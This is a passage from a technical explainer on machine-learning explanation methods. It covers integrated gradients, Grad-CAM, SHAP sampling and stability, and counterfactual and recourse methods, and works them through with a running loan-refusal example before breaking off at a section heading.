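An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, far too many to score using coalitions. Neural networks allow a method that needs less computation, because the procedure used to train them can also compute how fast the output changes with each input. These rates of change are called the *gradient*, and computing them all takes one pass forward through the network and one back. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 2 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for time in the job.

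A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears not to matter, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Their solution, *integrated gradients*, follows a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

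1. Choose a reference, such as a black image.
2. Create a series of inputs at equal steps along the line. For the black image, these are brighter and brighter versions of the photograph.
3. Compute the gradient at each step and average the results.
4. Multiply each feature's average gradient by the distance that feature has moved.

Shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the flat example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the rest, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a share of 1, the full change in the output.

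Like Shapley values, the shares should add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get the sum within 5% of that difference, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the sum every time. The check fails for the loan model, whose integrated gradients against the first reference applicant are −2 for income, −1.25 for debt and 0 for tenure. These add up to −3.25 instead of −5. The missing 1.75 points come from the sudden drop in the output when the line crosses the two-year mark. More steps wouldn't help, because gradients don't capture jumps. For the same reason, the method is unsuitable for decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps.

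For text, the line runs through the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each word, usually starting from all zeros, because words can't be gradually brightened like an image. The method then adds up the shares for each word's numbers to get the word's total share. In a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the words "how many" contributed to predicting a numeric answer. In a translation network, most of the share for the German word "Morgen" went to the English word "morning".

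The choice of reference matters here as well. Because the formula multiplies by the distance from the reference, a black pixel has a share of zero when the reference is a black image, even if the network recognises an animal by its black fur. The reference can also be an image of random noise, and comparing the two maps shows how much the choice affects the result.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same reference. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the reference is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also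 argued that their method was the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others found counterexamples to this claim, and prove that the method is unique under different sets of properties.

Pixel-by-pixel maps are often speckled and hard to read. *Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, shows larger regions instead. It uses a late layer of an image network, in which each unit produces a coarse grid showing where in the image it found its pattern:

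1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid: αₖ = average of ∂(cat score)/∂(cells of grid k).
3. Add up the grids using these weights and set negative totals to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × gridₖ).
4. Stretch the result over the photograph as a heatmap.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its map is bright where the network found patterns that raise the score for the chosen class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" highlight different animals, whereas some earlier gradient methods drew nearly the same map for both. The values don't add up to the score, and the map leaves out evidence against the class. The map is also blurry because its grid is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju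 and colleagues used. It can therefore show that the network responded to the cat's head without showing whether the ears or the whiskers mattered.

### Which values replace the missing ones

SHAP is usually run with a set of reference cases, which supply values for the features missing from a coalition. *Marginal* sampling draws these values from any reference case, while *conditional* sampling draws them only from cases that resemble the applicant on the features in the coalition. The two methods give the same shares when features are independent, but can give very different shares otherwise.

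Suppose the lender also records each applicant's district, which the model ignores. Half of the applicants live in a district where everyone earns €40,000, and half in one where everyone earns €50,000. Income adds 8 points to the refused applicant's score, one less than the average of 9. With marginal sampling, income's share of this one-point difference is −1 and the district's is 0. With conditional sampling, each has a share of −0.5, because knowing the district also tells you the income.

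An auditor could want either marginal or conditional values. The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends marginal values for debugging, because they show which of two correlated features the model uses, while conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reach a similar view, having found that a different choice worked better for a credit-risk model than for a biological study. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values, but notes that they can credit features the model doesn't use.

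Marginal sampling seems the better default for answering "why did this model refuse me?", since a district that isn't among the model's inputs can't have caused the refusal. Its serious weakness is that it runs the model on unrealistic cases. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house with a predicted price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, for which property tax had a SHAP value of 448. Some of the altered cases behind that figure had predicted prices near −1,000. A share many times larger than the output suggests that the model is extrapolating, and a histogram of its outputs on the altered cases will usually confirm this.

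The choice is often built into the software. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but then assumed the features were independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to marginal sampling. Recent releases of TreeSHAP also use marginal sampling by default (*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 2026). Conditional sampling also requires a model of how the features are related. One common option is to assume a multivariate normal distribution (*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, 2023), and any error in that assumption carries over into the shares.

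*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measured how much the choice between marginal and conditional methods changes feature rankings, using a score of 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. Agreement was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The paper recommends reporting both rankings when correlations are strong.

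*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives two correlated features shares with opposite signs, and advises checking correlations before trusting a list of top features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of closely correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once, so no sampling scheme removes the difficulty entirely.

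### How many samples are enough

Kernel SHAP usually draws both its references and its coalitions at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a model refused with high confidence. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another, they were savings, current account status and credit history. An applicant who received only one list would have no reason to doubt it.

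Hwang and colleagues used 100 reference cases, a common number in SHAP's tutorials. They cite an earlier study in which explanations became more stable as the number rose from 100 to 1,000, but using more cases takes longer. Even with 100 reference cases and 1,024 coalitions, explaining 9,000 decisions once took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

To detect instability, they run the explanation five times with different random seeds and compare all ten pairs of runs. One of their measures is

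Distance = 1 − (features in both top threes) / (features in either top three)

Two runs that have two of their top three features in common have a distance of 0.5, and the two lists for the refused applicant have a distance of 1. Comparing rankings matters because the shares may change only slightly while the order changes completely. If the top features keep changing places, the user should increase the number of samples or present those features as tied.

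Stable results can still be wrong. Replacing the reference cases with a few cluster averages made the explanations more consistent between runs, but they could differ sharply from those based on all the training data. Retraining the model with a new random seed also changed the explanations, and on smaller datasets it generally changed them more than resampling the reference cases did.

### Putting a range on each share

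Most attributions are single numbers with no indication of how precise they are. Running the attribution method repeatedly can give a range that covers sampling error, but that range applies only to the one model. A model trained on slightly different data might give quite different attributions. Researchers who want to use a model to learn about the world need a range that also covers this variation between models.

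*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) presents RuleSHAP, a method that estimates the uncertainty in each feature's Shapley value. It fits a weighted sum of the features and of many yes-or-no rules, such as "income below €45,000 and debt above €15,000". It draws thousands of sets of weights that are plausible given the data, and computes marginal Shapley values for each set. These give a range that, under the method's assumptions, has a 95% probability of containing the feature's true Shapley value. If the range includes zero, the data don't clearly show that the feature had an effect.

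In simulations with known answers, Spadaccini and colleagues found that RuleSHAP flagged fewer irrelevant features than two other Bayesian methods and detected more of the real effects. They also applied it to health records from Amsterdam and found a clearly negative association between smoking and blood pressure. They warn against reading the results causally and mention that blood pressure may be measured inaccurately in smokers, an error that a narrow uncertainty range doesn't rule out.

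RC Trust, Fokkema's research centre, describes RuleSHAP as an efficient way to compute Shapley values (*Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, news item, September 2026). Computing the values is efficient, but fitting the model on a high-performance cluster took from 40 minutes for 300 cases to nearly five days for 5,000. RuleSHAP also explains only the model it fits itself. A lender can't use it to put ranges on the Shapley values for decisions made by a model already in use. The lender would have to retrain that model on resampled data and see how much each value changes.

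## Finding the change that would alter the decision

The refused applicant can't use debt's share of −1.5 to work out how much debt to pay off. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching directly for a change that would alter the decision. The applicant can use the result without knowing the model's internal logic.

### The nearest approval

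The search minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant, x′ is the changed version, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The search takes three steps:

1. Start from random values for x′ and adjust them to make the sum as small as possible.
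2. Increase λ and adjust x′ again, until the output is close enough to y′.
3. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.

Suppose the desired score is 6, only debt may change, and each €10,000 change in debt counts as a distance of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the best x′ has €3,750 less debt and a score of 4.75. With λ at 1, it has €9,375 less debt and a score of 5.875. With λ at 10, it has about €9,940 less debt and a score of about 5.99. The score gets closer to 6 as λ increases but never reaches it, so the lender should set the desired score slightly above the threshold.

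Squaring the difference also penalises scores that are higher than necessary. A guarantor would raise the applicant's score to 7. With a large λ, the search would instead return a guarantor combined with €5,000 *less* income, because that scores exactly 6. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) avoids this with a penalty that drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold.

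### How the scale decides what is near

Income, debt and years in a job have different units, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose these spreads are 1 for income, 2 for debt and 4 for time in the job. Each of the following changes is enough on its own for approval.

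| Change | New score | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €10,000 more income | 6 | 1 |
| €10,000 less debt | 6 | 0.5 |
| One more year in the job | 6 | 0.25 |
| A guarantor | 7 | Undefined if most applicants have none |

The nearest approval is one more year in the job. If the lender's other applicants had more similar job histories, with a spread of half a year, the same change would have a distance of 2 and paying off debt would be nearest, even though the model and the refused applicant were the same. Finding a guarantor has no distance because most applicants don't have one, which makes the spread zero. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as 1, which would make finding a guarantor as distant as earning another €10,000. These distances reflect how much applicants differ from one another, not necessarily how much effort a change takes.

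Wachter and colleagues showed how much the scale matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With squared, unscaled distances, the changes for one student included raising a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible. With MAD scaling, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

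The search also gave race values such as 0.3 and −1, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it once with each permitted value and kept the result closer to the student's original data. The counterfactuals for black students then changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so the absence of a feature from a counterfactual's changes is not evidence that the model ignores that feature.

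In the loan model, the jump at two years can easily make a search that follows the gradient miss the nearest approval. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) reviews alternatives that don't need a gradient. Genetic algorithms mutate a set of candidates and keep the best. Integer programming can guarantee the smallest change, but it may be too slow for very complex models.

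### Fewer changes, more options

People can follow a counterfactual more easily if it changes few features. Adding up absolute changes, as the MAD formula does, tends to produce such counterfactuals, whereas adding up squared changes tends to divide the change among more features. If the refused applicant's time in the job can't change, the MAD counterfactual is €10,000 less debt. The squared version, with the same spreads, gives €8,000 less debt and €2,000 more income.

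Mothilal and colleagues also tidy up afterwards. They take each small change to a numerical feature and restore the original value if the decision stays the same. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), is better known for producing several counterfactuals at once, so that someone who can't make one change may be able to make another. It minimises

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

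where K is a table with the entry 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j) in row i and column j. Its determinant, det(K), measures diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they are very different.

In the loan model, the pair of debt and job changes has a diversity of 0.67 and an average distance of 0.375 from the applicant. The pair of income and debt changes has a higher diversity, 0.84, but is twice as far away on average. The user has to choose how to balance diversity against distance by setting λ₁ and λ₂.

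Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets. Even when they asked for ten counterfactuals at a time, nearly all were distinct and changed the decision. Searching repeatedly from random starts produced more duplicates and failures as the number requested rose. But DiCE's suggestions were further from the original cases, and some were strange. For a 22-year-old woman whom a census model predicted to earn under $50,000, one suggestion was to finish professional school, work 57 hours a week and get married. The suggestion probably included marriage because married people in the data earned more.

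### Routes through real cases

The closest profile that the model would approve may not resemble any real applicant. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of a severely disabled person who is refused life insurance and advised to do more sport. They add that models are less reliable where data are sparse, so a loan applicant could make the recommended change, be approved and then default.

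FACE requires both the destination and the route to resemble known cases:

1. Treat each known case as a point and link pairs that are close together, leaving out impossible moves such as getting younger.
2. Give each link a length equal to the distance between its two cases, multiplied by −log(density of the data halfway between them). Links through sparse regions become longer.
3. Mark as possible destinations the cases that get the desired output with enough confidence and lie in a dense enough region.
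4. Find the destination with the shortest route from the applicant.

On images of handwritten digits, FACE turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of real images, most of them zeros of gradually changing shape. For a loan applicant, a similar series could show intermediate steps, such as learning a skill before looking for a better-paid job.

FACE can recommend only cases already in the data, a serious limit when the data are sparse or have many features. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE by adding up how unlikely each small stretch of a route is, weighted by the length of that stretch. Domnich instead uses a distance that treats two points as close if many short routes connect them.

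Domnich also checks that each change is in a sensible direction. An explanation in which a couple has to raise one partner's income and lower the other's may match a real case in the data, but people will find it baffling. This check would also reject the guarantor with €5,000 less income.

### What a person can change

Changes to features such as age offer no recourse, so Ustun and colleagues built limits on what can change into the search in 2019. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write their version as

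minimise cost(δ), subject to f(x + δ) giving the other decision, x + δ being plausible and δ being feasible

where δ is the set of changes. *Plausible* means that such a person could exist, and *feasible* means that this applicant could make the change. If the refused applicant needs the money this month, waiting a year isn't feasible and the search has to choose among the other three changes. Limits can also leave nothing to recommend. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that an explainer restricted to changeable features may find no counterfactual at all.

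A list of permitted changes is not enough when changing one feature affects another. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If the two features are independent, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which brings the total to $225,000. An ordinary counterfactual ignores this effect, so its $25,000 raise is two and a half times the $10,000 needed.

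Ignoring such links can also lead to advice that backfires. For example, suppose an applicant has an income of €35,000, a debt of €20,000, five years in the job and no guarantor. The loan model gives a score of 5 and rejects the application. Another €5,000 of income would raise the score to 6, so the applicant finds a job that pays €40,000. Changing jobs resets the time in the job to zero, so the model deducts another 2 points for debt and the new score is 4.

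Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the changed features don't affect other features. They propose searching instead for the *action* that takes the least effort, using a causal model to calculate all its effects.

Few lenders have such a model. Wachter and colleagues had argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and that counterfactuals are useful without them, for instance to help someone spot an error in their records. That argument is reasonable for checking records, since correcting a wrong debt figure has no effect on income, but it is weaker when the lender is giving advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proposes a compromise that uses probabilities when the exact causal equations are unknown.

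Even a few simple rules help remove impossible suggestions. Mothilal and colleagues filtered out DiCE's suggestions in which someone gained a degree without getting older or dropped to a lower level of education. These made up over a third of the counterfactuals that changed education. A lender that can't build a causal model could still write a dozen rules like these.

### Intervals instead of single points

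A counterfactual is usually right on the edge of approval. If the refused applicant reduces the debt to €11,000 instead of €10,000, the score is 5.8 and the model refuses again. The recommendation "reduce your debt to €10,000" also leaves out that any smaller debt would work.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, search for a whole region of approvals. They minimise the distance from x to x′, subject to

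f(x′ + s) ≥ threshold, for every deviation s of size ρ or less

If ρ limits each feature separately, the region is a box, which gives the applicant an interval for each feature. There are infinitely many deviations to check, so the method alternates between two searches:

1. Find the nearest x′ that gets approval under every deviation on a list, which at first contains only "no deviation".
2. Find the deviation that lowers the output at x′ the most. If it leads to a refusal, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

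For the refused applicant, let income and debt each deviate by up to €2,500 and leave the other features fixed. Step 1 gives a debt of €10,000. In step 2, the worst deviation is €2,500 less income and €2,500 more debt, which lowers the score to 5. Step 1 then finds the nearest x′ that withstands this deviation, which has a debt of €5,000. No deviation now leads to a refusal, so the applicant can have any income from €37,500 to €42,500 together with any debt from €2,500 to €7,500. The safety margin adds €5,000 to the repayment at the centre of the box.

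The method works for decision trees and neural networks, but only numerical features can have intervals. An interval protects only against imprecise action by the applicant, and may not protect against changes when the lender retrains the model. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested intervals with users and found better results than with no explanation.

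### Counterfactuals for images

Applying the same objective to images produces unwelcome *adversarial examples*, which are images with changes so slight that people hardly notice them, but which make a classifier give a completely different answer. DeepFool, a method for producing such images, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

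The two differ in what a viewer can learn from them. An adversarial example adds tiny amounts to many pixels, and the result seems to lie just outside the range of real images. A useful counterfactual makes a visible change, such as turning a closed mouth into a smile. To get one, the search needs a third term. Domnich writes the objective as

loss(f(x′), y′) + λ × distance(x′, x) + β × R(x′)

where β is the weight of R, a penalty for unrealistic images like the one used in feature visualisation. In practice, a generative model trained on many real images does this part of the work.

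Most recent methods use diffusion models. DiME, from 2022, uses the classifier's gradient at each stage of noise removal to push the image towards the target class. ACE starts from an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to make it meaningful. FastDiME saves time by estimating the finished image in a single step, but *FiRe* (2026) warns that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

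*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) first uses a visual explanation method to choose which region of the image to change. This reduces unnecessary edits elsewhere, but any mistake in the explanation carries over into the counterfactual. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the user switch named concepts on and off. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, this method changed the classification at least as often as earlier methods and kept the images closer to the originals.

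Counterfactual images can also be useful in themselves. Domnich and colleagues trained a generator to alter CT scans so that a classifier no longer found a kidney tumour. Subtracting the altered scan from the original gave a rough outline of the tumour that was more accurate than those from saliency maps.

Allowing only realistic changes makes an explanation less faithful to the model. If a classifier responds to invisible noise, the adversarial example accurately shows this, and an engineer testing the classifier's security needs to know. A method limited to realistic changes will never show it. The generator may also add details that the classifier ignores, such as make-up along with a smile. Users can check for this by undoing the visible changes one at a time and running the classifier again.

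### Measures that conflict

Researchers usually compare methods on five measures:

- *Validity* is the share of counterfactuals that really get the desired output.
- *Proximity* is how close they are to the original input.
- *Sparsity* is how few features they change.
- *Plausibility* is how well they fit the distribution of real data.
- *Diversity* is the average distance between the counterfactuals in a set.

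Some papers define sparsity as the share of features changed, so lower is better, and others define it as the share left unchanged.

No search can maximise all five. Diversity conflicts with proximity, as DiCE's results show, because counterfactuals that differ widely from each other cannot all be close to the original input. Proximity conflicts with plausibility because the nearest approved inputs lie along the decision boundary, where there may be few real cases. Proximity can also conflict with sparsity. By squared distance, changing debt by €8,000 and income by €2,000 stays nearer to the original input than changing debt alone.

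Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) measured these trade-offs in *CEL* by running 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same models and data splits. No method was best at everything. CADEX, which adapts adversarial examples, found the closest counterfactuals for individual cases, but they fitted the data less well. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both learn the distribution of the data, almost always changed the decision and gave plausible results. DiCE changed the fewest features. Running times ranged from under a second for Wachter's method to over 470 seconds for CEGP.

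Furman and colleagues also tested methods that give one recommendation to many people. AReS, which looks for one fixed change for everyone, succeeded in only 17% of cases on census data. In the loan model, advice to pay off €10,000 would get some applicants approved but not others with the same score, because debt counts double for people new to their jobs. GLANCE gives each subgroup its own recommendation and almost always changed the decision, but it pushed people at the edges of a group towards unrealistic combinations of feature values.

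Much recent work aims to avoid running a new search for every person. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) distinguishes methods that optimise each case separately from those that sample possible changes and those that train one model to generate counterfactuals for any input in a single pass. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adapts diffusion models from images to tables.

For a refused applicant, validity and feasibility should come first, because even a very close counterfactual is of no use if it wouldn't change the decision or the applicant can't carry it out. A developer studying the decision boundary might reasonably care more about proximity.

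### Choosing among many counterfactuals

The refused applicant has at least four routes to approval, and a model with 30 features may offer thousands. Researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten algorithms' explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset and finds that they vary widely. Even very similar methods can change different features, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

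Each of these explanations can be true, so checking their validity doesn't settle which one to give. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that whoever chooses has considerable power. A lender that doesn't want to discuss how it treats people in new jobs could tell the applicant about debt and leave out the two-year rule. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this kind of selective reporting.

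One way to shorten the list is to drop any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining counterfactuals form a *Pareto front*. In the loan model, the income, debt and job changes each alter one feature, so they are equally sparse. The extra year in the job is the smallest change, so if distance and sparsity are the only criteria, the other two are dropped. The front depends on the criteria chosen, and if waiting time is also included, paying off debt may stay on it as well.

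*Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (Adams, 2025) describes a method for choosing counterfactuals based on what a person doesn't yet know. It models the person's own predictions and selects counterfactuals where those predictions are most uncertain. An applicant who already knows that debt matters would learn more from a counterfactual that shows the two-year rule.

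Another option is to let applicants ask for several counterfactuals and say which features they want to vary. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) favours this because no procedure can produce one counterfactual that is always enough to contest a decision. It acknowledges that repeated questions create privacy risks and that applicants may not know which facts are relevant. A lender could reduce the second problem by first giving applicants a short, varied list of counterfactuals and then inviting questions.

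## Why the methods give different answers about the same decision

The Shapley shares and the counterfactuals for the refused applicant seem to contradict each other. The lack of a guarantor has a share of 0, but finding one would raise the score from 4 to 7 and reverse the decision. Income has the largest share, −2, but the applicant could get the loan without earning more, by paying off €10,000 of debt.

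Both explanations are correct. The shares divide the five-point difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's. Neither applicant has a guarantor, so that feature accounts for none of the difference. If the reference applicant had one, the reference score would be 12 and the guarantor's share would be −3, the largest of the four. A counterfactual search can change any feature, including one that is the same for both applicants.

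### Necessary and sufficient features

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference using two ideas from the theory of causation. A feature's value is *necessary* for an output if changing that value alone would change the output. It is *sufficient* if keeping that value guarantees the same output, however the other features change.

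Changing any one of the refused applicant's four values, including the missing guarantor, can bring approval. Each value is therefore necessary for the refusal, but even three of them together are not sufficient.

Few features of a real model pass either test outright, so Mothilal and colleagues measure how nearly they pass. They request several different counterfactuals for each case and restrict what the search may change:

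Necessity = counterfactuals found by changing only this feature / counterfactuals requested

Sufficiency = success rate when every feature may change − success rate when this feature stays fixed

If the search succeeds just as often without touching a feature, that feature's sufficiency is 0.

Mothilal and colleagues applied these measures to the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three datasets. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. In German-Credit, which has 20 features, the necessity of each top-three feature was never above 50% and often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced nearly all the counterfactuals requested. The sufficiency of the top features was close to 0 in both German-Credit and Adult-Income, a set of census records.

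The LendingClub dataset, which contains loans from an American online lender, has one dominant feature, the grade the company gives each loan. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature almost always produced a counterfactual when the search had to find only one. But with DiCE as the search method, even this feature's sufficiency stayed below 20%.

The test puts the top features at a disadvantage because changing seventeen features together offers far more ways to reach another output than changing one. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it can supply at most one of the eight requested counterfactuals, and its measured necessity can't exceed 12.5%. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings carry some information about necessity, but a high rank doesn't mean that changing the feature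 would be enough to change the output.

The differences were larger for a neural network that used 222 features to predict whether a hospital would admit an emergency patient. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, this third feature was the triage nurse's rating of severity. Holding any of the top three features constant made no difference to the search, which found all the counterfactuals requested when the target was one per patient, and 68% of them when it was eight.

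LIME's and SHAP's importance scores for this network were almost uncorrelated. LIME gave most importance to the patients' complaints, and SHAP to demographic features, including race and gender. Someone checking the network for fairness could reach opposite conclusions depending on which method they used.

### Explaining the score or the decision

SHAP usually explains a model's score, while a refused applicant wants to know about the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights are poorly suited to explaining decisions. In one of their examples, three yes-or-no features all equal 1, the decision is positive if the score is at least 1, and

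Score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

A₃ can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is already 1, and by then the score is high enough. But the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃, which makes A₃ seem the most important.

An obvious fix is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, but these values don't show how many features the applicant would need to change to be approved. In the loan model, the decision changes only when income, debt and time in the job have all switched from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's, so each gets a share of −1/3. Now suppose the lender raises the threshold from 6 to 7, so that switching any two of these features is enough for a refusal. Each share is still −1/3, although the applicant now has to match the reference applicant on two of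 the three features to be approved, rather than one.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated lending system built on Lending Club data. For one refused loan, they let only the loan amount and the applicant's income change. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. When they made the threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant had to change both, but the SHAP weights stayed at 0.5.

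They also constructed a case in which a feature has a weight of 0 even though changing that feature alone reverses the decision. The feature pushes the decision one way in some orders and the opposite way in others, so its effects cancel out. The guarantor's weight of 0 comes from the choice of reference, but changing the reference may not remove this one.

One kind of counterfactual explanation lists the smallest sets of features that would change the decision if they took reference values. These explanations also depend on which reference is chosen. With the average borrower as the reference, one refused applicant had six explanations, including a loan amount that was too high. Only one remained when the reference was similar approved applicants, which was an income $32,568 lower than expected.

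*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) gives importance weights a precise meaning, which critics say they lack. For a yes-or-no output, Watson and colleagues prove that the value of a coalition, or set of features, is the probability of getting that output when those features keep the person's values and the others come from the reference. This probability measures the coalition's sufficiency, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it increases sufficiency. That average may suit an auditor summarising thousands of decisions, but an applicant can't tell from it which changes would be enough to get a different decision. Watson and colleagues prefer to report the sufficient sets directly.

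### Why a share can't predict the effect of a change

An applicant might hope to use income's share to predict what a small raise would do to the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the output minus the average reference output.
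- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal sampling have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the person's value and some reference values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a family of models that can combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

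Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. The theorem says that

Chance of being right if it rises + chance of being right if it falls ≤ 1

where each chance is for the least favourable model of that kind. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

The proof constructs two models with the same share and opposite behaviour. In the loan model, income adds 8 points at €40,000 and 10 points at the reference applicant's €50,000, so income's share is 8 − 10 = −2. A second model could give the same points at those two incomes, and so the same share, but have the points fall from 8 to 7 as income rises to €45,000 and then climb steeply to 10. With a €5,000 raise, the applicant would gain a point under the first model and lose a point under the second. Anyone who sees only the share has to give the same answer for both models about whether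 the raise would help, so they will be wrong about one.

The same construction works for any behaviour near the applicant. Because of linearity, we can consider each feature separately. Completeness then makes the feature's share equal to the function's value for the applicant minus the function's average over the references. Changing the function's slope farther from the applicant changes that average, so the share can be set to any required value. The guarantor's share of zero isn't an instance of the theorem, because having a guarantor is a yes-or-no feature and the reference applicant has the same value.

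A worst case may be rare among models that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions predicted how the output changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

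Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead, which is also how individual conditional expectation curves work. In one example, a model's output can't change faster than its inputs, and a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation for one question, but it tests directly what the user wants to know.

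### Credit for an irrelevant feature

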